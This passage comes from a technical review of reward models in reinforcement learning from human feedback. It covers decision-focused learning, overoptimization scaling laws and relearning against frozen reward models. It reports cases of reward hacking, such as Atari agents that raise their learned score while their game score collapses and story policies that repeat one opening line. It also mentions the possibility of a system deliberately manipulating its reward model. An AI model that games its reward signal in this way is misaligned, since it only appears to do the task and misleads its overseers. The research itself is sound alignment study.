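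Lambert and Calandra find three places where the mismatch can arise in training from human feedback. The policy may exploit errors in the reward model, the reward model may predict labelers' choices without tracking what evaluators later measure, and training the policy may damage abilities that the evaluation covers. As a symptom, they cite a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, apparently confusing a computer process with a living creature. Their position paper does not measure how much each of the three contributes. Direct preference optimization fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. This removes the gap between reward model and policy, but Lambert and Calandra note that choosing preference data and evaluating the result remain problems.

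They also explain why remedies from model-based reinforcement learning don't carry over directly. In that field, the environment supplies the true reward, so researchers can check or train a predictor against it. Human preferences provide no such signal. The decision-focused fit in the table needed the true rewards of all three lengths, and a team that knew those would not need a reward model.

### What the losses leave open

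A decision loss ignores most of what a prediction contains. For problems with a linear objective, Liu divides the space of possible cost vectors into cones, one for each plan that can be the best. Any two predictions in the same cone lead to the same plan, so they have the same loss. Multiplying every predicted cost by ten therefore never changes the loss.

Such a change does affect the Bradley–Terry loss, because raising a score gap from 1 to 10 raises the predicted preference from 73% to more than 99.99%. Keeping the scale is useful because doubling every score has the same effect on a policy trained with a KL penalty as halving $\beta$.

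Liu gives an inequality that explains why accurate predictions are reusable and good decisions are not:

$$\ell(\hat c,c)\;\le\;\mathrm{diam}(S)\,\lVert \hat c-c\rVert_* ,$$

where $\mathrm{diam}(S)$ is the largest distance between two allowed plans, and the last factor measures the prediction error in the matching (dual) norm. The right side contains nothing else about the decision problem, so a small prediction error guarantees a small loss in every problem of moderate size. The reverse doesn't hold, since a prediction far from the truth can still lie in the right cone.

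A similar guarantee exists for reward models. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, up to a constant, then the highest-scoring response is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, whatever set of responses the optimizer chooses from. But training controls only the average error over the sampling policy's responses, and rare responses hardly affect that average.

The two kinds of predictor also fail under different changes. Liu considers raising one route's cost by 5 in a region where it is already the worse choice. This is a large shift in the data by standard measures such as KL divergence, but the best route stays the same. A decision-focused predictor can still work after that shift, yet fail when the alternative route's price changes, as in the two-route example. A reward model can fail when only the mix of responses changes.

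In practice, stronger optimization can resemble a larger set of allowed plans. Relaxing the KL penalty doesn't change which responses are possible, but it lets the policy make rare ones common, much as if a planner had gained new routes. The comparison with decision-focused predictors is most useful for ordinary reward models in this case.

### Learning to rank plans

The closest technical link is from decision-focused learning to preference learning. Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues (2022) observe in *Decision-Focused Learning: Through the Lens of Learning to Rank* that a predictor needs only to rank the allowed plans correctly. If the plan with the lowest true cost also has the lowest predicted cost, the decision loss is zero.

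Their example has two items, with true costs of 2 and −5, and the planner may choose neither, either or both. The best plan is to choose only the second item. One model predicts costs of −1 and 1, and another predicts 5 and −11. Both have a squared error of 45, but the first model leads the planner to choose only the first item, which costs 7 more than the best plan, while the second leads to the right choice. A pairwise ranking loss distinguishes the two models. It compares the best plan with each of the other three and, wherever the model predicts a higher cost for the best plan, adds the difference. The first model's loss is 4 and the second's is 0.

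Another of their losses is nearly identical to the one used for reward models. Write $f(v,c)$ for the cost of plan $v$ when the costs are $c$, and let $Q$ be a stored pool of plans. Each plan gets the probability

$$p_\tau(v\mid c)=\frac{e^{-f(v,c)/\tau}}{\sum_{v'\in Q}e^{-f(v',c)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the cheapest plans stand out. Training brings the probabilities computed from predicted costs close to those computed from true costs. If the pool holds only two plans, the predicted probability of the first becomes $\sigma\big((f(v_2,\hat c)-f(v_1,\hat c))/\tau\big)$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the negative cost divided by $\tau$ as the score. The remaining difference is the target, which is a probability computed from known costs instead of a labeler's choice.

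The pool is necessary because most problems have far too many plans to list. Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues start it with the truly best plan for each training example, following earlier work by Mulamba and colleagues. During training, the predictor produces costs for an example, and with a fixed probability the program runs the solver on those costs and adds the resulting plan to the pool. If the predictor badly underestimates the cost of a road, the solver picks a route along it, the route enters the pool, and the ranking loss begins to penalize the mistake.

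Sampling new comparisons from the current policy can correct a reward model in the same way. As a response that the model overrates becomes more common, labelers see and reject it, and refitting lowers its score. Without new samples, the data would contain no evidence of the mistake.

The correction takes much less work in operations research. The true costs of every training example are on record, so the program can calculate the cost of any new plan without asking anyone, whereas each new response from a policy needs a new human judgment. The pool also contains the best plan for each example from the start, but nobody knows the best response to most prompts. Comparing a policy's responses with one another cannot reveal that a much better one exists.

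In tests on scheduling energy use, calling the solver for 10% of the examples worked about as well as calling it for all of them. In the smaller problem, with the loss based on plan probabilities, calling it for 10% gave a regret of 1.67%, compared with 1.72% for all, and cut each pass through the data from 100 seconds to 25. This suggests that a pool need not be updated after every change in the predictor, although the comparison did not include a pool that was never updated.

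Like other decision-focused losses, the ranking losses gave up accuracy in the predicted costs. On a shortest-path problem where a linear model fitted the true costs very poorly, the probability-based loss cut regret to 12.4%, compared with 28.5% for squared error. Its predicted costs were still far from the true ones, partly because multiplying all the costs by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. A predictor trained on pairwise comparisons can therefore still be tied to one problem. Whether it is depends on which plans the pool contains and whether the loss also requires the predicted cost differences between plans to match the true ones.

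### When the loss itself is learned

Another method from operations research is even closer to reward modeling. In *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) replace the decision loss, which is flat almost everywhere, with a smooth function learned from examples. They call this function a locally optimized decision loss.

The procedure handles each training example separately. It adds random noise to the true quantities, such as the click rates of several websites, to produce thousands of slightly wrong predictions. It runs the solver on each prediction, records the resulting decision loss, and fits a simple function to these results. One version of the function is a squared error that gives more weight to quantities that affect the decision more, such as the value of an item that only just fits in a knapsack. Other versions allow errors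 in different quantities to interact, or penalize overestimates and underestimates differently. The procedure then trains the predictor on the learned functions, without calling the solver again.

In both cases, a learned function replaces an evaluator that is slow to consult, and another model then trains against that function. The learned loss corresponds to the reward model, the solver to the human labelers, and the predictor to the policy. The circularity is also the same. Fitting the loss requires sampling the mistakes the trained predictor will make, but the predictor can't be trained until the loss exists. Shah and colleagues get around this by assuming that the predictor's outputs will be close to the true values, so the fitted loss is valid only near those values.

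They tested the assumption on a problem in which an advertiser picks two of five websites. They measured the error of five versions of the learned loss against the real decision loss, both near the true values, where they had fitted each version, and at the predictions the trained model later made. Decision quality is 0 for random predictions and 1 for perfect ones.

| Error near the true values (×10⁻²) | Error at the trained model's predictions (×10⁻²) | Decision quality |
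|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 1.06 | 1.91 | 0.85 |
| 0.94 | 2.22 | 0.80 |
| 1.04 | 4.48 | 0.58 |
| 0.92 | 5.58 | 0.50 |

Near the true values, all five versions were about equally accurate, and the most accurate one led to the worst decisions. At the trained model's own predictions, the error varied more than sixfold, and decision quality fell steadily as the error rose. Five points from one problem make a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if a reward model's accuracy on its original data were a weak predictor of its accuracy after optimization. A team using this method can at least measure the error at the new predictions by calling the solver.

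The best learned losses still beat squared error in all three problems Shah and colleagues tried, and beat a hand-designed substitute in two. A neural network used as the loss did well in two problems but led to worse-than-random decisions in the third, which the researchers attributed to the network's lack of convexity.

### Reward models that depend on a policy by design

Some reward models have an optimizer built into their training. The mildest case is a reward model that developers refit while the agent learns, as Christiano and colleagues did. Its data come from successive policies, and at each stage its scores only have to help the current agent improve. Good results from training the two together don't establish that the final reward model could train a new agent by itself.

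Adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, goes further. It uses demonstrations by an expert instead of preferences. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behavior from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce behavior that the discriminator attributes to the expert. If $p_E(y)$ and $p_\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of behavior $y$ under the expert and the policy, and the two supply equal amounts of data, the best possible discriminator outputs

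$$D(y)=\frac{p_E(y)}{p_E(y)+p_\pi(y)},\qquad \log\frac{D(y)}{1-D(y)}=\log\frac{p_E(y)}{p_\pi(y)}.$$

The second expression, a common choice of score, has the same form as the score that Pukdee and colleagues derived for comparisons between a good and a bad generator. Here, though, the bad generator is the policy in training, so the target changes whenever the policy improves. Once the policy matches the expert, $D$ is one half and the score is zero for everything either of them does, so the discriminator contains no information about which behavior is better.

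Stopping earlier doesn't yield a general-purpose reward either. Suppose an expert takes actions $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while an early policy takes them with probabilities 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01. The scores, $\log(p_E/p_\pi)$, are −0.29, 0.46 and 2.30, so the expert's rarest action scores highest. If developers freeze these scores and optimize the early policy with a KL penalty of $\beta=1$, each probability is multiplied by $p_E/p_\pi$, which gives exactly the expert's probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is that ratio to the tenth power, and the policy takes action $c$ almost every time. The frozen score is right for only one starting policy and one strength of optimization, so it resembles a decision-focused predictor much more closely than a Bradley–Terry model does.

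Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, build the dependence into the objective for learning from preferences. They argue that the usual loop of training a policy, collecting comparisons and refitting the reward model treats the comparisons as fixed data, although the reward model helped to determine them. Their alternative is a bilevel problem, meaning an optimization problem with another one inside it:

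$$\max_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\tau_1\sim\pi_\nu}\big[\log P_\nu(\text{the recorded choice between }\tau_0\text{ and }\tau_1)\big],\qquad \pi_\nu \text{ maximizes the reward } r_\nu .$$

Here $\nu$ stands for the reward model's parameters, and $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ are two stretches of behavior by the policy that this reward model produces. Changing $\nu$ alters the predicted choices, as in ordinary training, but it also alters the policy and hence the behavior that people compare. The method estimates this second effect by working out how the best policy would shift after a small change in the reward, much as some decision-focused methods differentiate through a solver.

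On simulated robot tasks such as walking and opening a door, the method needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing ones. A simulated teacher generated the preferences from the true reward, and the curves are averages over five runs. The convergence proof shows only that the method reaches a stationary point of the objective, and it assumes exact gradients.

The objective measures how predictable people's choices are, not how good the behavior is, so it is still not a decision loss. The average log-likelihood cannot exceed −0.69 for a policy that always behaves so well that people are indifferent between any two samples, but it can reach −0.20 for an erratic policy if 95% of people agree on the better sample in each pair. Taken literally, the objective could therefore favor a reward that leads to the erratic policy. The robot results suggest that this did not do much harm in those experiments,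 and the general framework of Chakraborty and colleagues allows other measures at the upper level.

A theoretical analysis from May 2026 keeps a prediction loss but measures it where the optimized policy will be. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose true reward depends on a single hidden direction, known as a single-index model. A two-layer network learns the reward from noisy numerical ratings, not from comparisons. They weight the squared error as the best policy under a KL penalty would reweight the inputs, by $e^{r^*/\beta}$, with the observed rating $y$ standing in for the unknown true reward $r^*$:

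$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{y/\beta}\,(y-\hat r(x))^2\big].$$

At $\beta=0.1$, an input rated half a point higher than another counts about 148 times as much.

They then bound how much true reward the policy loses because of errors in the learned scores. Up to a constant, the bound is the weighted prediction error, divided by $\beta$ and multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor measures how well the weighted data represent the ideal policy, the policy that the learned scores produce, and a path of policies between them. Reducing $\beta$ brings the policy closer to the best behavior but loosens the bound, so they recommend choosing $\beta$ from the range where the bound is still tolerable.

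The coverage factor matters because weighting toward good outputs can hide serious mistakes. If one input has a true reward of 0 but a learned score of 1, and another has a true reward and learned score of 1, then at $\beta=0.1$ the first gets about 22,000 times less weight, so its error barely affects the training loss. But the optimized policy raises both probabilities by the same factor. A reward model that is accurate for the policy developers want can therefore still be wrong for the policy that optimization produces.

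Higuchi and colleagues also consider weights computed from an earlier, frozen reward model, which is closer to practice. The bound then gains another factor that grows when the weights concentrate on a few high-scoring inputs, and they present this as a statistical mechanism behind overoptimization. Because this is an upper bound in an idealized setting, a weaker guarantee does not necessarily mean that performance falls. In their analysis of the network's first layer, a very small $\beta$ may place most of the weight on misleading samples before the network has found the hidden direction, so the proof requires milder weighting at first and allows stronger weighting later.

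### What one can infer from the likeness

For both kinds of predictor, success with one optimizer is weak evidence of success with another, because only errors that affect the first optimizer's choices would show up. The table from Shah and colleagues supports measuring a learned score's accuracy on the outputs of the model trained against it. Liu's advice on data collection also partly applies to reward models. Observations near the point where two plans are equally good are more useful than observations where the choice is obvious, and labels are likewise most useful on responses that compete for the highest score. But a reward model also needs labels on responses that seem clearly bad, because a wrong score could put one of them among the top-scoring responses.

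Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives no assurance that it will be good even for the policy it was fitted to, and in the example with three lengths it ruined the first policy trained on it. Decision-focused training gives some assurance, because it penalizes errors that lead to bad plans. Despite the likeness, a learned reward need not be specific to a policy. If the model is flexible enough, the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and coverage is good, more comparisons still lead to scores that any policy can use. More data do not bring the same benefit to a predictor trained only on the decision loss, because every prediction in the right cone remains equally acceptable.

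The likeness is also of little help in choosing remedies. A planner who wants a reusable forecast can retrain the predictor for accuracy, but reward models are already trained for accuracy and need better data coverage or a more suitable model class. Making them more decision-focused, by weighting the data toward one policy or differentiating through that policy's training, may improve that policy but make the scores less useful for others.

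## How quickly do the scores fail as a policy is optimized against them?

Overoptimization usually sets in gradually, with true reward rising at first, then leveling off and falling. Measuring this decline with human labels is expensive because the differences are small and researchers need new judgments at every stage of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of the labelers.

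### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true reward. A policy wrote 100,000 pairs of responses, and for each pair this gold reward model labeled the response it scored higher as the winner. The researchers kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and scored the results with both that model and the gold one. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

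They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, mostly with the KL penalty switched off. The other was best-of-$n$, which leaves the policy unchanged: the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The selected responses follow a new distribution, and its KL divergence from the original depends only on $n$:

$$\mathrm{KL}_n=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This follows from ranking all possible responses by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank $v$ of a random response is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rank of the best of $n$ has density $nv^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ responses must all rank lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected responses. The factor $n$ contributes $\log n$, and the power of $v$ contributes $-(n-1)/n$.

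The formula assumes that no two responses tie. If a policy writes only two responses, each half the time, selection cannot raise the divergence above $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. The difference should be small for long texts, because each one is very improbable.

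Gao and colleagues write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and describe the gold reward with two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends downward. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. The researchers found the formulas by trying different forms, not by deriving them. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data only up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

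As an illustration, suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$. Under best-of-$n$, the gold reward is $d-0.25d^2$, which peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$.

| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, the scores fail slowly as computing effort increases. Ten samples per prompt give most of the available gain. Taking 1,000 samples instead of the optimal 147 loses only 5% of that gain, and losing all of it would take about 24 million samples.

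The curve for reinforcement learning is harder to use as a guide because its peak, at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, is very sensitive to the coefficients. With $\alpha=1$, raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.3 lowers the best-of-$n$ peak from 4 nats to 2.8, but lowers the reinforcement learning peak from about 403 nats to about 106. These figures only illustrate how the formulas behave and can't show which method is safer, because the two methods have different fitted coefficients in practice.

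The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less orderly. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado. The small reward model scored it much higher than the sponge, but the gold model gave it −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the sponge. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge. The gold model only stands in for human judgment, so the experiment measures how far a reward model departs from its labels but leaves out any difference between those labels and what people want.

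### What moves the peak

Larger reward models withstood more optimization. $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ was enough for every size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, but using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

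Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and assumes that each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

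$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The budget matters because a policy can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ by moving $K$ nats, even if every reward is known. The data matter because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than the best relevant response among those, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The researchers recommend a budget of about $\log(pM)$. By this rule, doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 nats more optimization, which for best-of-$n$ means roughly doubling $n$.

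They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish between the two. With noise-free labels, the test favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger models. Both curves imply that the peak rises slowly as comparisons are added. When $M$ increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%. They added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the result doesn't show the effect of more comparisons on the same prompts.

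Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both policies. This suggests that larger policies don't exploit a reward model sooner, which is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two policy sizes. The researchers also warn that their curves may break down for a system that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

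Overoptimization follows the same pattern in policies trained without a separate reward model, by methods such as direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also describes how often GPT-4 preferred these policies' responses to those in the dataset, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

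### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose one response in a million from the sampling policy gets a score 10 points too high, and all other scores are correct. The average error is only 0.00001, but if that response has the highest score, an optimizer that maximizes the score without restriction would produce it every time.

The missing condition concerns the density ratio, meaning how many times more probable a response is under the new policy than under the sampling policy. Write $\mu$ for the sampling policy, $\pi$ for the new one, $r^*$ for the true reward, and $\varepsilon$ for the average absolute error of the scores under $\mu$. If no response is more than $C$ times as probable under $\pi$ as under $\mu$, then

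$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\big|r(y)-r^*(y)\big|\;\le\;C\varepsilon .$$

Among all policies that satisfy this limit, the one with the highest average score has at most $2C\varepsilon$ less true reward than the best one, because the scores can overrate the former and underrate the latter by at most $C\varepsilon$ each. A low average error therefore limits the loss if the density ratio stays small.

Best-of-$n$ meets the condition with $C=n$. A response can be selected only if it is among the $n$ samples, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its original probability. With an average error of 0.01, the best of 10 responses has an expected error of at most 0.1. For the best of 1,000, the limit is 10, which is too large to be useful when the gold scores have a standard deviation of one.

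A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a limit on the density ratio, because the divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over all responses. Under a limit of 4 nats, a policy can produce a response that originally had a one-in-a-million probability about a third of the time, which is a density ratio of more than 300,000.

Reducing the average error far enough would also work in principle. If every possible response has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ under the sampling policy, then $C$ cannot exceed $1/p_{\min}$, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ protects against every optimizer. This has little practical value for language, because a response of 20 words, each with a probability of one in ten, has a probability of $10^{-20}$, and the average error would have to be even smaller.

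A fitted reward model can fail for the same reason even when the fit is statistically sound. Aouad and colleagues cite a result from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons*, which studies rewards that are linear in known features. The standard fit converges to the true reward as data accumulate, but a policy trained on it can still fail. A policy trained on a cautious version of the fit succeeds if the data cover the relevant responses well enough.

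### Falling success in a household game

In some tasks, researchers can measure true reward directly, without a gold model. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The game determines whether the player succeeded.

Choudhury had the starting policy play 10,000 games and used the results to estimate how likely each action was to lead to success. He fitted a process reward model to these estimates. The policy then proposed pairs of responses, the reward model chose the better of each pair, and training made the chosen response more likely. The success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the average process reward on validation data kept increasing.

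The cause could be prediction error in situations the starting policy rarely reached. It could also be the policy mismatch that Qiao and colleagues describe, since the labels record the earlier policy's chances of success. The success curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

Choudhury explains that success and process reward can diverge because the policy drifts too far from the training data or because the reward model was fitted to too few games. He reports that he controlled for drift and investigated the second cause with reward models fitted to 10,000 and 70,000 games, but he shows the divergence only for the smaller set. When he trained several reward models on different parts of the data, all of their scores kept rising, so the mistakes the policy exploited were probably not peculiar to one sample.

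### Better judges that train worse policies

A newer kind of reward model compares two responses and outputs its verdict as text. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied these judges on creative writing. They fitted a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the winner. This judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts as training labels for smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

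The researchers trained two versions of each smaller judge. They trained one to give only a verdict, using supervised learning on the correct answers. They trained the other to write out its reasoning before its verdict, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on held-out pairs of human-written stories.

Each judge then trained policies. A policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and training made stories like it more likely. The gold judge compared versions of the policies saved over about 460 training steps, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. In seven of eight matched settings, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. Its average advantage over all eight was 126 points, or a win rate of about 67%.

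Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60. In one run, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters trained a policy of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501, while its rating from the judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions are comparable.

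The researchers also stopped the training of one reasoning judge at several points and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 was 79.2% accurate but trained a better policy than the version from step 300, which was 82.3% accurate. Both versions come from the same training run, so the difference between reasoning and answer-only judges can't explain this result.

Raychev and colleagues point out that two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions. A wrong verdict reverses the training step for that pair of stories. Many of a judge's mistakes tend to cancel out if they are unrelated, but if the judge often errs in favor of the same opening line, the mistakes add up and the policy learns to use that line. An accuracy figure counts both kinds of mistake equally. This could explain the results, but the researchers lacked the records to test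 it.

The main comparison does not isolate the effect of writing out reasoning, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method. The gold judge was an answer-only model from the same family, so it may prefer the same kinds of stories as the answer-only judges. A different, larger judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies and preferred the story from the policy trained with an answer-only judge in 42 of them, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. A policy with a high gold rating may therefore have exploited weaknesses in the gold judge too.

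Judge size had a more consistent effect for the answer-only judge. Increasing it from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's average gold rating, over its five best versions, from 1,467 to 1,630. The results for policy size look less reassuring than those of Gao and colleagues. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of training. These results don't directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who located the peak by KL divergence, because policies of different sizes may move different distances in the same number of steps.

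### Does distance cause the failure?

Best-of-$n$ shows that distance from the original policy does not alone determine the outcome. If ties are negligible, the KL divergence depends on $n$ and not on the scorer, so choosing the best of 147 samples always gives a divergence of 4 nats. The gain in gold score also depends on which responses the scorer favors. If the gold model does the choosing and its scores are normally distributed, the average gain is about 2.6 standard deviations. If the scorer assigns each response a fixed arbitrary number unrelated to its quality, the expected gain is zero. The reward model in the earlier illustration gains 1.

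Random errors in the scores don't explain the fall either. Gao and colleagues consider a reward model whose score equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings, on average,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold reward. When the two variances are equal, this is half a point. The policy gains less than its scores suggest, but harder optimization always brings some further gain. To get an actual decline, the noise must have a different distribution or the errors must be systematic. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is systematic error outside the training data, such as a reward model that has learned to favor long answers and continues to do so after extra length has stopped helping.

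The theory of Aouad and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Suppose each score equals the expected true reward given the comparisons. Then for any policy that chooses using only those comparisons, the expected true reward equals the expected score, however far the policy has moved. Responses that the data don't cover receive an average score, so optimization doesn't favor them over responses known to be good. Under this assumption, further optimization may bring no more gain, but it can't lower the expected true reward. The expected true reward can fall only if some scores are higher than the data justify.

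Experiments that change the reward model while keeping its data source fixed support this view. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models fitted to the same number of comparisons remained more reliable at the same distance. In an experiment illustrating their reweighting method, Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model without new data and reached a higher final reward, while standard PPO stagnated. The old comparisons evidently still contained useful information about the new policy's responses that the original fit had not used.

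Some failures also happen while the policy is still close to the data. In another of Choudhury's experiments, with a process reward model fitted to 10,000 games, the policy's success rate fell from 64% to 32% early in training and then recovered. He attributes the drop to noise in the reward model. If distance from the data were the main cause, we would expect the policy to do worse later, after it had moved further away. When he mixed in estimates based on 70,000 games played by a reference policy, training was much more stable, and success reached 82%.

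In the creative-writing study, greater distance from the starting policy went with better results. Raychev and colleagues used an answer-only judge and varied the strength of the pull toward the starting policy. Among the saved versions with a recorded KL divergence, the highest gold rating was 357 under the strongest pull, at 0.06 nats, and 1,122 under the weakest, at 0.89 nats. The KL figures are approximate because the researchers had smoothed them. All the policies stayed within about one nat of the starting policy, so they may not have moved far enough for the gold rating to start falling.

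Distance still matters because it limits how much damage a given average error can do, and it predicts the gold reward well for a fixed reward model and method. But KL divergence can also increase because of changes that don't affect reward. If a policy starts every answer with a greeting that it previously used once in 50 times, and changes nothing else, its KL divergence from the old policy is 3.9 nats, even if greetings change neither the reward model's score nor the gold model's.

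KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing methods of optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy, measured in KL divergence, than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement in gold reward. When they plotted gold reward against the reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL limit that works for one reward model and one method may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

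## Can a frozen reward model train a different policy?

A frozen reward model can sometimes train a different policy, but a good result with the first policy doesn't show that it will. Researchers test this by relearning, which means freezing a learned reward model, training a new policy on it from scratch, and measuring the new policy's true reward. In the previous section's experiments, the policy usually started close to the one that generated the reward model's training data. In relearning, the new policy starts with behavior that the reward model may cover poorly, and researchers add no new labels during training.

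Relearning can fail in two ways. The scores may be wrong, rating bad behavior above good, or they may rank behavior correctly but differ so little across the new policy's behavior that training makes hardly any progress. The new policy's learned score helps distinguish these cases. If it is high while true reward is low, the scores are wrong, but if it stays low, the optimizer has failed to find the behavior that the reward model favors.

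### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents on nine Atari games, using expert demonstrations and comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. The agent and the reward model learned together, as in earlier work by Christiano and colleagues. Most of the labels came from a program that compared clips by the game's true score, and the largest label schedule had 6,800. For each game, the researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it.

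The new agent did not do significantly better than the first in any game, even though it had the finished reward model from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the new agents exploited loopholes in the reward model. Their learned score rose dramatically while their game score collapsed. Since the learned score rose, the optimizer was working well, and the problem was in the scores the reward model gave.

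*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduced one of these results as an example of an agent gaming its reward model. The published training curves show one run per game, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs. The results from the other six games are evidence that freezing a reward model doesn't always make it unusable.

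Checks on the first agent's behavior would not have revealed the problem. When Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned against true reward for their trained agents, the reward models fitted to the program's labels looked well aligned over long stretches of play in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. But these plots cover only what a successful agent does, and a new agent has to pass through many other situations before it plays that well.

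The three failures were in the three games the team had added because useful behavior in them is hard to discover. Demonstrations had guided the first agents through these games, so the comparisons may have included few other ways of playing. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Leike and colleagues argue that a reward model has to be accurate in situations the agent has never visited, so that it can steer the agent toward good behavior it hasn't tried and away from bad behavior. They consider a change in the data more serious for the reward model than for the policy, because further training with an intact reward model can sometimes repair the policy, but the policy can't be used to repair the reward model.

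### Better samplers, worse relearners

The Atari test was a small part of a longer paper, but McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made relearning the main subject of *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They use "sampler" for the agent that learns alongside the reward model, because its behavior supplies the comparisons. The "relearner" is a new, randomly initialized agent trained on the frozen reward model.

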